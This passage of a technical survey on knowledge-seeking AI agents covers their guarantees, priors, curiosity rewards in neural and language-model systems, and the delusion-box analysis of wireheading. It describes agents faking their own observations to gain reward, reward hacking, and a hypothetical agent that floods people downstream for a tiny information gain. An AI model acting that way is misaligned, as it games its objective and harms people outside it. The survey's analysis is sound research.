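They also compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. The agents searched square grids for a cell that dispensed a reward 75% of the time, planning only six steps ahead. Averaged over 50 runs, all three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and outperformed Thompson sampling. They think this is probably because the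 Thompson agent often picked a hypothesis that placed the reward beyond its planning range, and then moved at random. As they acknowledge, exploring such a grid well means visiting new cells, so the experiment is an easy test for an agent designed for every computable environment.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can satisfy the strong guarantee even if it falls into a trap at the first step. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a proof that every asymptotically optimal agent is eventually incapacitated. This result led to an alternative that explores under a mentor's guidance.

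### What an exact version would require

No computer can calculate the mixture over all programs exactly. A computer can run the programs side by side and add each one's weight when that program reproduces the history, so the estimate rises toward the true value. But it has no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will add its weight later.

Leike and Hutter showed that for knowledge-seeking agents with finite horizons, the values of both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent are limit computable, but choosing the best action from the converging estimates is harder. Suppose the estimates for two experiments are currently 0.531 and 0.529 bits. If the true values differ, the estimates will eventually settle into the right order. If the true values are equal, the estimates may keep switching order forever, and the agent's choice would switch with them.

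An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't have this problem, because it can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better. Leike and Hutter proved that near-optimal versions of both agents are limit computable. For exactly optimal versions, they could show only that the choice lies one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. Above the limit-computable level, a machine needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will stop. Leike and Hutter expect that this result can't be improved, but left the question open.

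They also doubt that BayesExp is limit computable in its original form, so they replaced its optimal policies with near-optimal ones whose margins of error shrink over time. They proved that the resulting agent is limit computable and keeps the weak guarantee. According to Cohen and colleagues, no computable policy can have Inq's strong guarantee, because none can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

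A limit-computable agent is still far from a working program. It would have to let a calculation converge before every action, with no way of knowing when the result was close enough. The theorems don't cover a machine that runs out of time and acts on its current estimate.

### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero. The bound on prediction errors needs this assumption because it limits the divergence to the expected gain divided by the true environment's prior weight, which gives no limit when that weight is zero.

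An agent can become confident in a false hypothesis if it doesn't consider the true one. Suppose the red button lights the lamp 60% of the time, but the agent considers only 25% and 75% possible. Each time the lamp lights, the odds in favor of 75% triple, and each time it stays dark, they fall to a third. After 100 presses with 60 lights, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one in favor of 75%. The agent then expects to learn almost nothing more from the button and will choose any action it expects to learn more from, although its forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points.

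The agent's predictions can also fail to converge. If the lamp lights half the time and the agent keeps pressing the button, the odds rise and fall, returning to even infinitely often. Each time the odds are even, another press has an expected gain of 0.19 bits. By its own measure, the agent always has something to learn from the button.

Cohen and colleagues call the assumption "very unassuming" when the hypotheses include every computable environment, which covers anything a program could simulate, with or without randomness. But that set may not contain a world with another agent of the same kind in it. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so an environment that includes AIXI may not be computable. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike constructed a larger set of hypotheses that can include such agents. He proved that reward-seeking agents based on Thompson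 sampling over this set converge to approximate equilibria, in which none could gain much by changing its policy alone. The result does not cover knowledge-seeking agents.

A designer could instead choose a much smaller set. With finitely many suitable hypotheses, a computer could run Inq, and the theorem would still hold if one of them were true. But the designer would have to know enough about the environment to include the true one, and a set small enough for a computer to handle is more likely to leave it out.

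## Does it run out of things to learn?

If an agent's prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect to learn only a finite amount over its lifetime, whatever it does. But it won't become passive as there is less left to learn, because it will pursue any remaining information as firmly as it pursued the first bit.

### Where the limit comes from

A hypothesis h has prior weight w₀(h) and weight wₙ(h) after n observations. If h is true, the nth observation multiplies its weight by wₙ(h) ÷ wₙ₋₁(h). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio measures, in bits, how far the observation moved the agent toward the truth. The expected information gain of a step is the average of this logarithm over all hypotheses and the observations they predict.

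When the logarithms for n steps are added up, every intermediate weight appears once above the division sign and once below it, so it cancels. The sum is

log₂ [wₙ(h) ÷ w₀(h)]

No weight can exceed 1, so this sum cannot exceed log₂ [1 ÷ w₀(h)]. Averaging over the hypotheses by their prior weights then gives

total expected gain ≤ Σₕ w₀(h) log₂ [1 ÷ w₀(h)]

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. Cohen and colleagues use the same cancellation in their proof about Inq.

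The chain rule of information theory leads to the same result. Under this rule, the information a history carries about the hypothesis is the sum of what each observation adds to the earlier ones, so the total expected gain is the mutual information between hypothesis and history. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) expresses this as the expected number of bits needed to identify the environment minus the expected number still to be learned.

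Suppose a lamp is behind one of eight doors, and the agent considers each door equally likely. It has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to learn about which of these eight deterministic worlds it is in. An instrument that shows which half of the remaining doors hides the lamp would give 1 bit per use and find the lamp in three steps. An agent that can only open doors one at a time may need seven steps. The gain it can expect before it starts is 0.54 bits from the first door and falls steadily to 0.25 bits from the seventh, which it will probably never need to open. These seven expected gains also add up to 3 bits.

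*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a general form of this decline for agents that learn in repeated episodes: the expected gain in an episode is no more than the average so far. Gains can still rise within an episode, as when an agent walks to a laboratory before running a test.

The agent may collect fewer than 3 bits, since some doors may be locked. The limit depends on the agent keeping its history, because an agent that could erase its memory might learn the same facts again.

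### Priors with infinite entropy

The limit is useless if the prior's entropy is infinite, which is possible even though the weights add up to 1. Suppose an agent divides half of its prior weight equally among 4 hypotheses, a quarter among 16, an eighth among 256, and so on, squaring the number of hypotheses each time it halves the weight. Finding the right hypothesis within the first three groups takes 2, 4 and 8 bits. Multiplying each figure by its group's weight gives 1 bit. The same is true of every later group, and there are infinitely many, so the total is infinite.

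*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that universal priors, which weight hypotheses by simplicity as Solomonoff's does, also have infinite entropy. For any computable prior, a universal prior gives each hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the computable prior gives it. The prior with the growing groups is computable, so a universal prior must include a scaled-down copy of its long tail, which makes the entropy infinite.

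An agent with such a prior never runs out of things to learn. If it sees one of four symbols at each step, it can expect to gain at most 2 bits per step, so the expected information left is still infinite after any finite number of steps.

The 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues allows any prior over a countable set of hypotheses but concentrates on one based on Solomonoff's. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues chose a prior with finite entropy. If K is the length of the shortest program for an environment, they make its weight proportional to

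2^(−K(1 + ε))

where ε is a small positive number, instead of 2^(−K). With ε at 0.01, this makes the weight of a 1,000-bit program 1,024 times smaller, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A hypothesis contributes roughly its weight times its length to the entropy. The extra factor shrinks exponentially while the length grows only in proportion, so the sum is finite.

However, the entropy grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The finite amount of information that Cohen and colleagues say there is to gain therefore depends on ε, which the designer chooses.

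One bound holds even when the entropy is infinite. Because the mixture includes the true environment's predictions, the expected total divergence of those predictions from the mixture's, along the agent's own path, cannot exceed

log₂ [1 ÷ prior weight of the true environment]

If the true environment has a weight of 2^(−1,000), the bound is 1,000 bits. It covers only the agent's errors in predicting the results of actions it takes, and doesn't limit how much the agent still expects to learn about other hypotheses.

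If the prior has finite entropy, the expected total information gain in a particular true environment is at most the entropy divided by that environment's prior weight. For an entropy of 20 bits and a weight of 1/1,000, the bound is 20,000 bits. The 20-bit limit applies to the average over all the environments the agent considers possible, so an agent in an unlikely one may gain far more.

### Learning more than expected

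Even in a world that the agent considered likely, its gains can add up to more than the prior's entropy. Suppose the agent gives salt and sugar equal weight, so it can expect to gain at most 1 bit about the jar. A 90% reliable strip indicates salt, for a gain of 0.53 bits. A second strip indicates sugar, which returns the agent to equal weights and adds another 0.74 bits. The gains total 1.27 bits, although the agent knows no more about the jar than when it started.

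This can happen because the Kullback-Leibler divergence counts every change in belief as a gain. If gain is instead defined as a fall in entropy, the second strip cancels the first, and the total over a lifetime can never exceed the entropy of the prior. The difference doesn't affect the agent's choices, since the expected gain is the same under both definitions.

*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) measures gain differently, as the decrease in what the agent's model is missing compared with the true environment. A misleading strip counts as a loss by this measure. The agent can't calculate the measure without already knowing the true environment, so it has to plan with a predicted gain instead.

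### When little is left

As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. The same is true of information gain. If every plan offers a thousandth of the information it once did, their ranking stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice.

If one plan offers 0.001 bits of information and every other plan offers none, the agent will certainly follow that plan. It will do so even if the plan takes years of digging, as long as the result comes within its horizon.

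BayesExp and Inq explore less as the expected information gain shrinks, and pursue reward instead. An agent whose sole objective is information gain keeps exploring because it has nothing else to pursue.

The agent can run out of things to learn completely only in special cases. In a deterministic world, a single observation that contradicts a hypothesis eliminates it, so an agent that considers only the eight doors has nothing left to learn once it finds the lamp. Noisy evidence never eliminates a hypothesis completely. After four strips that all indicate salt, an agent that began with equal weights has 0.002 bits of uncertainty left, and a fifth strip indicating salt reduces this to 0.0003. If the agent has only the jar to learn about, it will keep using strips forever.

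For an agent that considers all computer programs as hypotheses, every action always has some expected information gain. However long the agent's history, some programs fit everything so far but disagree about the next observation. Late in its life, the agent's choice between two actions may depend on tiny differences between far-fetched hypotheses.

When expected information gain is exactly zero, all actions are equally good and the tie-breaking rule decides. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the choice of rule irrelevant. That is correct for the agent's own value, but the choice may matter a great deal to people nearby. For example, if the rule picks the first action on the agent's list, the agent will repeat that action at every step from then on, whether it is "wait" or "open the valve".

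An agent with a short horizon can also be indifferent between plans while there is plenty left to learn. If it looks six steps ahead and the nearest unopened door is ten steps away, every plan has an expected gain of zero. Whether the agent ever reaches the door depends on how it breaks the tie.

The amount left to learn can also grow after it has nearly run out. Suppose an agent gives one hypothesis a weight of 99.99%, and 1,024 others share the rest equally. The agent has about 0.0025 bits of uncertainty left. If an observation then rules out the leading hypothesis, its uncertainty rises to 10 bits. With more hypotheses sharing the remaining weight, the increase could be arbitrarily large.

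### Does it become harmless with age?

The agent's indifference to scale is one reason to doubt that it would become safe once it had learned nearly everything and had little left to gain by disturbing anything. Three other reasons concern how much remains to be learned and what it takes to learn it.

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) describes maximizing information gain as an optimal approach for a stationary setting, where the quantities to be learned stay the same. But change doesn't always give an agent more to learn. Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to fill a jar with salt or sugar. A single hypothesis can fully describe this procedure, and once the agent is nearly sure of it, each day's contents are still unpredictable but teach it almost nothing. If the designer instead supplies a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of fillings,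 all equally likely, the agent gains 1 bit every morning. An agent that considers only deterministic programs keeps learning from a random display for the same reason.

Even when the total is finite, the bound doesn't limit how long the agent may take to collect it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that in some computable environments, a feature appears at ever longer intervals. If it appeared only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent would have just 19 chances to observe it in its first million steps. A long period in which the agent learns nothing new is therefore weak evidence that it has finished learning.

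The limit on total gain applies to what the agent expects, and those expectations may be wrong if the true environment is not among its hypotheses. For example, the agent described earlier thinks a lamp lights either 25% or 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Its prior has 1 bit of entropy, so its expected total gain is at most 1 bit. But each time its weight on one hypothesis goes from 50% to 75% and back, it records about 0.40 bits, so three round trips exceed the limit. Because the weights keep returning to even, the recorded total grows forever.

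The agent can also make the opposite error. Suppose the lamp lights 60% of the time, but the agent becomes almost certain that the rate is 75%. It then has little left to learn by its own measure, but its predictions are still wrong.

**Damaging experiments.** Some hypotheses make the same predictions for every harmless action, and only a damaging experiment can separate them. Suppose an agent controls a reservoir and doesn't know whether each of its two pumps works or whether the dam can withstand twice the usual pressure. Testing each pump takes a minute and yields 1 bit. If the agent is 99.99% sure that the dam would burst, testing it has an expected gain of only 0.0015 bits.

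While the pumps are untested, an agent that prefers larger gains sooner will try them first. An agent that expected the flood to end its own learning would also have a reason to leave raising the pressure until last. Once the agent has tested the pumps and has nothing else to learn, neither reason to wait applies. The damage to people downstream is external value, meaning it matters to them but isn't part of the agent's objective, so 0.0015 bits is enough to make the agent raise the pressure.

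Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a related result for reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. If the environment never allows near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The result applies to Inq, whose exploration fades, so an agent can explore less and less and still eventually try everything that remains within its reach. The theorem doesn't cover agents that seek only information.

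## What happens when the idea is built into working programs?

A working program can't weigh every computable environment or compare every plan, so it needs a world model small enough to store and a planner that stops early. Both simplifications change how the agent behaves. Orseau and colleagues tried the information-seeking agent in toy experiments in 2013 and reported that it behaved as expected. Aslanides later wrote AIXIjs, which runs all three knowledge-seeking agents in a web browser. As far as he knew, nobody had compared them experimentally before.

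### Three agents in a maze

The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, some of which are walls. At each step it can move to a neighboring tile or stay where it is, and it observes which of the four tiles around it are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which gives 100 points 75% of the time and otherwise looks like an empty tile. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value the points, but it can learn from receiving them, as it can from any other observation.

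Using one hypothesis for every possible maze would be impractical, because even a 6-by-6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion arrangements. Aslanides therefore used two smaller models. In the location model, the agent is given the layout and the reward rate, and each hypothesis puts the dispenser on a different tile. A single reward shows which tile is correct. Visiting a tile without getting a reward is weaker evidence that the dispenser is elsewhere, since the real dispenser gives nothing a quarter of the time.

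The tile model keeps a separate estimate for each tile. The agent therefore has to learn the layout, and finding one dispenser doesn't rule out others. After n visits to an empty tile, the agent assigns a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) to the tile being empty. This is 2/3 after one visit and 9/10 after eight, and it never reaches 1.

AIXIjs plans by Monte Carlo tree search, a method developed for computer Go. At each step the agent simulates 600 sequences of actions and observations, each six steps long. It generates the observations from its own model and updates its beliefs as if those observations were real. The search favors actions that have scored well so far but also tries those it has tried less often. The agent then restores its original beliefs and takes the action that looks best. With its discount factor of 0.99, an agent that planned exactly would count gains hundreds of steps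 away, but this planner ignores everything beyond six steps.

The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps, over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Squared probabilities | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

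With the location model, all three agents stop exploring deliberately once the dispenser gives a reward. The information-seeking agent has nothing left to learn, so it values all actions equally and wanders at random. The other two stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only thing in the maze they can't predict. Aslanides attributes the information-seeking agent's higher score, measured as the share of tiles visited, at least partly to its random walk. This score is therefore a poor measure of learning here, because an agent that finds the dispenser on its tenth step has learned everything its model allows but may still score badly.

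With the tile model, most of the uncertainty remains after a payout, and the information-seeking agent had visited over 90% of the grid after 100 steps. Aslanides and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found the dispenser early and kept moving. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

However, AIXIjs doesn't calculate exact information gain for the tile model. Instead, it rescales the tiles' estimated probabilities of being a dispenser so that they add up to 1, and uses the entropy of the result. The agent with the best score in the table therefore maximized a proxy for information gain.

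In another experiment, Aslanides put a noisy tile next to the starting position. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The entropy-seeking agent and the agent that uses squared probabilities stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, like the viewer of the detuned television in Orseau's interview with MIRI. The information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally, because noise didn't change its beliefs. Aslanides designed this maze to trap the other two agents, but the ordinary dispenser had also trapped them unintentionally.

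The entropy-seeking agent probably did worst with the tile model because of its planner. To compare plans, the planner rescales their scores using the lowest and highest possible values. Squared probabilities and information gain have known limits, but the entropy-seeker's score has no upper limit, so the programmer must pick an arbitrary maximum. If the maximum is too low, the agent chases extremely unlikely observations. If it is too high, all plans look nearly equal and the search spreads its samples too thinly.

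With the location model, the entropy-seeking agent and the agent that uses squared probabilities collected more reward than a version of AIXI with the same model and planner. They benefited because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but an agent that maximizes expected reward should still do at least as well. Giving AIXI's planner 2,000 samples instead of 600 made little difference. Aslanides thought a programming error was implausible and left the result unexplained, so small differences between agents in AIXIjs deserve some caution.

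### Neural networks instead of hypotheses

Camera images have far too many possible values for a list of hypotheses like those in AIXIjs. Researchers instead train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what will follow each action. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, and each setting of them amounts to a different hypothesis about the world.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives two reasons why exact expected information gain cannot be computed for complex world models. First, nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly to so many parameters, and approximating it by repeated sampling is too slow during training. Second, the agent needs accurate forecasts to work out which action would teach it most, but it is still learning to make them.

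*Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes VIME, a system from 2016, as rewarding information gain about the learned dynamics. VIME approximates the change in the agent's beliefs about the parameters by storing a bell curve for each one, whose center is the current estimate and whose width expresses uncertainty. If an observation moves the center of one curve from 0 to 0.5 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new curve from the old is 0.24 bits. VIME sums these divergences over all parameters and adds the total to any ordinary reward as a bonus. It treats the parameters as independent, so it can miss what the agent has learned about how they are related.

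Another approach is to train an ensemble of several networks and look for actions whose results they predict differently. If each network counts as an equally likely hypothesis, the agent can use the earlier formula, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for such an ensemble, expected information gain equals this measure of disagreement. With five networks, the expected gain can never exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, however little the agent knows.

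Many systems simply measure how widely the networks' predictions vary. Plan2Explore (2020) uses this measure to train an exploring agent inside a learned world model. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the method to driving, and its agent explores without any external reward while the world model is being trained. The agent is close to a pure knowledge-seeker only during that phase.

Disagreement between networks can also handle noise. After enough flips of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, well-trained networks all predict about 0.5. Because they agree, the agent stops seeking out more flips.

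However, ensemble agents may plan less carefully than AIXIjs, which updates the agent's beliefs within each imagined future. *CIG* (2026) describes a set-up for its comparison with Plan2Explore in which the ensemble learns only from recorded experience, while the agent practices on imagined sequences. Adding up the ensemble's disagreement along such a sequence can therefore count the same discovery twice.

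In the earlier jar example, two test strips give 0.74 bits in total and the laboratory gives 1 bit, so an agent with a two-step horizon walks to the laboratory. If the agent doesn't update its beliefs while planning, it counts the first strip's 0.53 bits twice, gets 1.06 bits and chooses the strips instead. *CIG* proposes a reward based on conditional information gain, which in information theory means the information an observation adds to earlier ones.

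Training several networks also takes a lot of compute. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead samples several futures from one model and treats the differences between them as uncertainty, which its planner weighs against progress toward a goal. The model generates each future from random numbers, and the paper relates this measure of uncertainty to the information that a future carries about those numbers. If the numbers fully determine the future, this information equals the entropy of the forecast, so the agent could seek out noise, as an entropy-seeker does.

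The substitute for information gain that takes the least computation is prediction error, which rewards the agent wherever its model predicts badly. For the fair coin, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 forever. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits Burda and colleagues (2018) with describing this as the noisy-TV problem. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold a remote control and turn it on by accident. In either case, the agent keeps returning to the television because it can't learn to predict what will appear.

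Schmidhuber's alternative is to reward improvement in prediction. This avoids the problem in principle, but improvement is hard to measure. Suppose a network predicts 0.5 for the coin, sees a 1 and raises its prediction to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.20, which looks like progress. If the next flip is a 0, moving the prediction back to 0.5 looks like progress too.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested these rewards in a world where some cells were predictable and others random. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for one-step improvement had an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The paper's own method rewards cumulative improvement and uses a second network, the critic. This method took over 21,000 fewer steps than the one-step method to reduce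 the error to 3.0. The paper attributes the one-step method's poor result to false rewards on noisy cells and doesn't claim that random exploration is better in general.

Some of the 2026 systems use curiosity mainly to decide what data to collect. *Learning to See through Action* presents DySCOVER, in which a world model's curiosity signal helps a robot find useful images for training its vision. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), a network estimates the information gain from each possible move by predicting several possible results and calculating how much uncertainty would remain after each. It then chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to the estimated gain, so unlike Orseau's agent, it often takes a less informative action. The estimate is not part of the network's training loss.

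### Language models that search

Researchers have also begun to reward language models for finding information. A model that searches for documents before answering a question usually gets a reward only for the final answer, and that reward doesn't show which searches helped.

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for each search. The program samples 12 answers from the model without the retrieved text and 12 with it. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", by checking whether each implies the other. The total probability of each group represents the model's belief in that answer.

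Hu and colleagues reward the model for increasing the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. In theory, the reward would be the fall in the entropy of the model's beliefs, but entropy also falls when a model becomes confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives two cities a probability of 50% each, and a misleading page raises the wrong one to 95%. The entropy reward would be 0.71 bits, while theirs would be −3.32. The training program needs the correct answer in advance to calculate their reward. The model also receives a reward for an exactly correct final answer.

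The method raised average accuracy on seven question-answering tests. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6%, compared with 30.1% for the best other method at that size, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1%, compared with 36.9%. On one test, Bamboogle, the smaller model scored 14.4%, much worse than some other methods, the best of which scored 32.0%.

Hu and colleagues also varied the weight on information gain. Average accuracy was 29.9% at a weight of 0, 34.6% at 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. They conclude that too much emphasis on information gain reduces accuracy. But accuracy didn't rise and fall smoothly, since 0.2 did better than 0.4 and 1.0 did better than 0.8, so the best weight is uncertain. They didn't test information gain without the reward for a correct final answer.

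One paper proves that expected information gain is never negative for a model that follows Bayes' rule, but notes that language models don't follow it perfectly. Misleading or "poisoned" text can increase a model's uncertainty and make the realized gain negative. The paper treats this as a useful penalty on searches that confuse the model.

However, good evidence can also have a negative gain under the entropy definition, as in the example of the test strip that indicated sugar. If the jar really holds sugar, penalizing that test would discourage the agent from correcting its mistake. The reward that Hu and colleagues used avoids this problem. It would give the test 2.32 bits, because the test raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 50%.

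Their results also show why an agent may need to plan several searches ahead. To find out where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed, a model needs one document that names the band and another that gives its city. Together, the documents produced more information gain than the sum of their separate gains. An agent that considered only the next search would undervalue the first document.

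Other researchers also measure gain against a known answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, IGPO, that rewards each step for changing the model's probability of the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) calculates this probability with a frozen copy of the model, so that the reward doesn't drift as the model learns. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which search paths to extend during training. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "information gain" is the overlap between the retrieved text and the correct answer.

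*InfoPO* (2026) calculates information gain without a known answer, by comparing how likely the model's next action is with and without the user's latest feedback. It rewards feedback that changes this likelihood. False feedback could also change it, but the paper reports that high scores mostly occurred at steps relevant to the task. In practice, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a much simpler rule, under which the model loses points if it gets exactly the same observation again. The model would never lose points for revisiting a page with a running clock, because the text keeps changing.

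Almost all of these language models also receive a reward for completing their task. When the training program measures information gain against a known answer, the model learns to answer a question that someone else has chosen. An agent that sought only knowledge would drop that question as soon as it expected to learn more elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that information gain can help a model with a task, but they give little evidence of how a model would behave with no other goal.

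### Which guarantees survive?

If the information-seeking agent always finds the most informative plan, it provably learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose instead that its planner can miss a plan worth 0.05 bits, and that the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.1. The earlier bound then allows the true prediction to diverge from the agent's by 0.5 bits, so the agent's probabilities could be off by up to about 42 percentage points. A planner that looks only six steps ahead may miss plans worth far more than 0.05 bits.

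The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A neural network's design limits what it can represent, and similar networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all five networks in an ensemble wrongly predict that a car will stop on ice as quickly as on dry road, they agree, so the agent has no reason to test the brakes there.

The limit on total gain still applies in some systems. *CIGPO* rewards each change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so the rewards add up to the difference between the final and initial logarithms, even if the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 1/8, the model can gain at most 3 bits in total, however many documents it reads.

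*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) gives up this property by rewarding increases in the model's belief in the correct answer without penalizing decreases. If the gain is measured in bits, a model whose belief rises from 1/8 to 1/2, falls back to 1/8 and returns to 1/2 receives a reward of 4 bits for a net gain of 2. The reward also includes an efficiency term that may discourage such reversals. The paper reports that its method improved performance at every model size it tested.

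An ensemble also has no fixed limit on total information gain, because retraining changes the networks themselves, whereas Bayes' rule only reweights an agent's hypotheses. Networks that agreed about a familiar place can disagree about it again after training on data from somewhere else, and the agent may then go back to relearn what it had forgotten.

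## Does a knowledge-seeking agent resist wireheading?

Wireheading means getting a high score by manipulating the signal or measure of success instead of doing what it was meant to measure. The word recalls a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the measurement itself. A robot that drives in circles to collect a reward for moving forward is reward hacking but not wireheading, because its sensors still measure its movement correctly.

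A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward signal to tamper with, so the comparison with wireheaded rats is exact only for reward-seeking agents, as Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). But any agent that can control its inputs might feed itself observations that satisfy its objective. Ring and Orseau designed the delusion box to find out which agents would do this.

### The delusion box

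Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a box that stands between it and the agent. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The program is a function d that converts every incoming observation into the one that the agent receives:

observation received = d(observation sent)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can later make it show a constant image, a perfect reward or anything else. The box alters only what the agent observes, not its memory or beliefs, and the inner environment has no access to the program.

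The agent doesn't know about the box when it starts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough that P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, is as high as their arguments require.

**The reward-seeking agent.** Statement 1 is that this agent will use the box. It can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least P per step. Let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Not using it is then worth at most

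P × r + (1 − P) × 1

which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is better once P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent must be about 67% sure that the box exists, and if r is 0.9, about 91% sure. Higher honest rewards only delay the decision. The agent needs to replace only the reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the condition is that its camera shows a finished house. If three faked images would be enough and building the house takes ten steps, using the box is worth at least P × 2^(−3) and building the house is worth 2^(−10). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/128. The longer the real work would take, the less sure the agent has to be, which is the argument for Statement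 2.

**The prediction-seeking agent.** This agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes roughly log₂(1/w) errors before it settles on an environment, or a group of environments, with a prior weight of w. Suppose all environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/32, while the true one has a weight of 2^(−1,000). The agent will make about five errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but about a thousand before it learns how the inner environment works. According to Statement 3, it won't wait that long. Like the goal-seeking agent, it will use the box to stop observing the inner environment, which could only cause it more errors. It will program the box to show something predictable instead.

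### Why the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by discarding programs that contradict its history. If it sets the delusion box to show a fixed sequence, every program that includes a box predicts that sequence, so the agent can't discard any of them. In this example, the total weight of the remaining programs never falls below 1/32. If the agent observes the inner environment instead, it can discard many of these programs and bring the weight down toward 2^(−1,000). Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

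In the interview with MIRI, Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment, but it can't introduce new knowledge, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, though he wasn't completely sure.

Ring and Orseau call most of their reasoning "arguments" instead of proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs. Statement 4 also concerns an unusual agent, which is "optimal" in the sense that it already knows its environment and uses that knowledge to plan. Its utility still depends on the prior weights of programs that a learner would have to rule out, so it chooses the actions that would teach a learner the most. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving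 the same way.

Orseau's convergence proof gives that expectation some support. But the agent in Statement 4 has the fixed-distance horizon that lets it put off a decisive test forever, and nothing in its objective would stop it from spending that time in the box.

A learning agent that isn't sure whether the box exists, or what it does, can learn something by trying it. If the agent considers two possibilities equally likely and one trial would settle which is true, that trial has an expected information gain of 1 bit. Once the agent knows how the box works, it no longer has this reason to use it.

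A firmer argument comes from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that applying a known function to an observation can't make it more informative. An agent that receives the original observation could always run the function itself, so it can learn at least as much with the box switched off.

Suppose there are two lamps and the agent's hypotheses, all deterministic, make the four combinations of on and off equally likely. Observing both lamps yields 2 bits. A program that always shows the same picture leaves 0 bits, and one that reports only whether any lamp is lit leaves 0.81 bits. A program that swaps "on" and "off" leaves all 2 bits, so the agent is indifferent to using it, even forever. The agent has reason to avoid the box only when using it loses information.

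This argument also applies to the information-seeking agent in random environments, which Ring and Orseau exclude by considering only deterministic programs. However, it requires the agent to know what the function will do to every possible observation, which is demanding for an agent with limited computing power.

### Noise from outside

The box applies a fixed function, so it can't generate randomness. The agent that Ring and Orseau recommend for its resistance to the box is drawn to noise, but it can get noise from the world instead. Orseau conceded in the interview that the agent's attraction to a detuned television could well count as "self-delusion".

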